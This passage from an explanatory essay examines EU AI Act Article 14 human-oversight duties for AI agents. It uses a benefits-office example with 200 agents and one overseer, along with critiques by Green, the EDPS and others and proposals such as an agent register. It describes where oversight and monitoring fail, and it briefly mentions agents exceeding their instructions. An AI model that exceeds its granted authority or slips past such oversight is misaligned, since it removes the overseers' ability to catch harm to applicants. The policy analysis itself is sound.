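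Many systems will have longer to comply, because a system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so a recruitment firm could apparently go from 20 agents to 200 without having to comply, if the design stayed the same. Firms that regularly replace the AI model behind their agents may lose the exemption sooner, depending on which changes count as significant.

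The amendments did not change the text of Article 14. They weakened a separate duty to make staff knowledgeable about AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the stricter duty to choose competent overseers kept its wording.

### Abilities, with no prescribed design

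Article 14 describes what overseers must be able to do, but it doesn't specify whether a company should use approval, monitoring or advance limits. Under management by consent, overseers use their power to disregard an output whenever they refuse a proposal. Monitoring also fits the text, because overseers may "reverse" an output, which implies that it can take effect before they see it. A provider could also build advance limits into the system, such as a rule that agents may not stop anyone's existing benefits.

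None of these designs is enough by itself. A company whose staff approve every action would still need a way to stop the system, and those staff would have to understand what they approve. If the company sets limits in advance, somebody must still monitor what happens within them. A company could therefore comply with Article 14 through human-in-command, human-on-the-loop or a mixture of the two.

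### One overseer and 200 agents

Suppose a benefits office has 200 agents that decide applications, and one employee oversees them. Each agent decides six applications an hour, so together they decide 1,200 an hour, or 8,400 in a seven-hour day. If a proper review takes five minutes, the employee can review at most 84 applications a day, or 1% of them. The office would need 100 reviewers to approve every decision.

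Article 14 does not limit how many agents one person can oversee, so the office has to work out which of the five abilities this employee actually has.

The ability to stop the system depends least on the number of agents, because one button can halt all 200. A drill could measure how long the last agent takes to stop and check whether any application is left half-decided. It should also test whether the employee knows when to press the button, since Knight Capital's technicians could have disconnected their router but had no clear guidance on when to do so. A long halt is not a safe state for people who need money for rent, so the office would also need staff who can decide urgent cases by hand.

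Learning the system's limitations isn't much harder with 200 agents than with one if they all run the same software. Monitoring them is harder because the employee has to rely on totals. If the agents normally refuse 20% of applications, they refuse about 1,680 a day, and chance typically moves that figure by about 37 in either direction. A fault that wrongly refused another 200 people a day would be obvious, but one that wrongly refused ten a day would not show in the total, even though it would harm 50 people in a working week. The office could test the employee's monitoring by adding known faults to a copy of the dashboard and timing the response.

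The employee can interpret and override only the decisions they open. They have authority over the other 8,316 each day but never look at them. The office could test how well the employee judges the 84 they open by having them record their own decision before seeing the agent's, and asking an expert to settle disagreements. Counting overrides wouldn't be enough, because an employee who overrides often may be making the results worse.

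A training certificate would show that the employee has heard of automation bias, but only a test that includes deliberately wrong decisions would show whether they resist it. Article 14 doesn't clearly require such a test.

This employee can therefore stop the fleet and notice large faults, but can't protect most applicants from a wrong refusal. Once the article applies, a regulator might accept this as "appropriate and proportionate", or might decide that people who depend on benefits need closer oversight.

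### Green's criticism: a task people can't do

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argued that laws of this kind are fundamentally mistaken. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be meaningful. He put the European Commission's draft of the AI Act in the last group.

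The best-known law in the first group is the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which already applies. It gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them. Unless an exception applied, the benefits office could not leave refusals entirely to its agents, even if Article 14 allowed it. Green objects that any nominal human involvement satisfies such a law if it is read literally, so it may encourage organisations to add a person who approves everything. European data protection authorities had already said in 2018 that token human involvement doesn't count.

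Green argues more broadly that people can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, even when they have real authority. Some follow bad advice, as when police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. People also reject good advice. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations, a common remedy, sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more.

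Green argues that the policies then do harm by making faulty systems seem acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the program. Green points out that this reasoning is circular, because the program has to change some sentences to improve sentencing, and there is no reason to use it if it may never change one.

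Oversight policies also shift blame from the leaders who adopt a system to the staff who use it. After a false facial recognition match led to a Black man's wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but they had little say in whether the department used the system.

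This criticism applies to some parts of Article 14 more than others. It applies directly to the employee's 84 reviews, but hardly at all to a stop button or an advance limit. Green defines human oversight as judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision, and most of the evidence concerns people who receive advice one case at a time. Not all the evidence on individual reviews is negative. Green cites one evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

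Article 14's requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system partly answers the charge that human oversight legitimises bad systems. If nobody can oversee a system effectively, a regulator could argue that it doesn't comply, however many people the deployer assigns to it. But the article gives no test of effectiveness, so a company could claim compliance with a trained employee, a dashboard and a button. The Act also only partly solves the problem of blame, because its duties fall on the provider and the deployer, but an employer can still discipline the employee whose name is on the approval.

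### Oversight as an institution

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution, and still does not want governments to let algorithms decide unsupervised. An agency would have to explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. When officials trust an algorithm only if people frequently override it, they should improve it or stop using it.

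Later work accepts much of this criticism but is more hopeful about improving the overseer's job. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists false assumptions about oversight, including that overseers know what to do and have real authority. Several of its examples are failures of management more than of attention. In Poland, advisers at public employment offices could officially override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they were overworked, and some managers discouraged or prohibited it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, employees were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare recipients, but their targets rewarded them for the number they issued.

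A more careful employee would not have fixed either scheme. Article 26 also requires that overseers have authority and support, and if regulators enforce them, these requirements could matter more here than those for competence and training. An office that gave its overseer a daily quota of approvals, for example, would have trouble showing that it supported them.

Good intentions may also conflict with an employer's interests. The EDPS describes research with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. An overseer can therefore fully understand a discriminatory output and still let it through.

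The EDPS recommends outside audits that examine the overseers as well as the software. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with the approval rate for Claude Code, this figure alone doesn't show whether the officers were careless. Airports test their screeners more directly, using software that inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then tells the screener whether they spotted them. The benefits office could do the same with fictional applications, and no real applicant would suffer if the employee missed one.

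The EDPS also draws on Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, who wants oversight to rest on "institutionalised distrust". Organisations should assume that overseers can be mistaken, biased or too close to the people they check. Laux's six principles, as the EDPS summarises them, call for:

- a detailed justification for using the system;
- limited terms or rotation for overseers;
- decisions by several people;
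- narrow mandates for the bodies involved;
- a right to challenge the results in court;
- publication of how the oversight works and how well it performed in tests.

The benefits office could meet some of these cheaply, for instance by rotating the overseer every few months. Collective decisions cost more. If two employees independently reviewed the same 84 applications, the office would pay for twice as much review but still cover only 1% of the decisions.

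*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Laux co-wrote, describes a framework that spreads oversight over several groups of people, in at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs. In systemic oversight, specialists look at results over days or weeks and redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, officials or compliance officers enforce laws and contracts. The employee at the dashboard would probably miss the fault that wrongly refuses ten people a day, but an analyst could find it after a month by comparing refusals across groups of applicants.

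Gaube and colleagues measure effectiveness by how much oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. This is a better standard than counting reviews, and it answers part of Green's objection because oversight can fail the test. It is also harder to apply, because the office would need to know how many wrong refusals happened with the overseer and how many would have happened without one. It could estimate this by having experts re-examine a random sample of decisions from before and after review.

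Like Green's, these proposals all call for evidence that oversight works and for organisations to take responsibility for it. The main difference is that Green would keep the system out of use until the agency has that evidence and the public has approved, while the others concentrate on how to design and test the oversight. Article 14 is closer to Green's proposal in requiring effective oversight before a provider sells the system, but it doesn't provide for public approval or require anyone to publish how many mistakes the overseers catch.

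### Rules written for agents

The AI Act's oversight rules were designed for AI systems in general. The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI", but under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes for the organisations that assess whether systems comply.

Singapore has addressed agents directly in its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit in advance what agents can do and which tools and data they can access, and define when a person must approve an action. It is voluntary, whereas companies that break the AI Act will face fines.

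Singapore's approach would give the benefits office more practical guidance. The office could let agents grant benefits up to a certain sum but require a person to approve every refusal. At 1,680 refusals a day and five minutes each, this would take 20 reviewers instead of 100. Article 14 permits the same arrangement but doesn't suggest it. The reviewers could still approve refusals without reading them properly, so the office would have to test these reviewers too.

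*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) goes further and proposes changing the legal system around agents. It argues that agents act too fast and on too large a scale for existing legal processes, and that human span of control, meaning how much one responsible person can direct, needs a supplement. Technical permissions can determine which files an agent may open, but they don't establish who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone had the right to give it that power.

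Under their proposal, a register would tie each agent to one or more identified legal persons, which can include companies. Machine-readable legal documents would set out the agent's authority, and software would check its actions against those documents and the law in force at that moment. If the benefits office's agents tried to stop a payment, for example, the software would check whether the current rules allowed it, without waiting for the employee. The responsible person could withdraw an agent's authority through a "legal kill switch".

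This is an elaborate form of advance limit, and it would work best for rules that a computer can check, such as an age threshold or a filing deadline. Benefits law also contains terms like "hardship", which somebody has to interpret. An AI model interpreting them can make the same kind of mistake as Claude Code's classifier, which sometimes misread what a user had agreed to. Blycha and colleagues list drafting and the human interface among the limits of their proposal, and empirical validation among the open questions.

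They also argue, citing mainly Australian and other common-law cases, that directors already have reason to act, because published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions make such harm foreseeable. A responsible director therefore could not approve an agent without some way to limit and revoke its authority. If courts agree, a company could be liable for an uncontrolled agent well before any law specific to agents applies. The register might also reduce Green's worry about scapegoats, because it could name the company that chose to run 200 agents, not the employee assigned to watch them.
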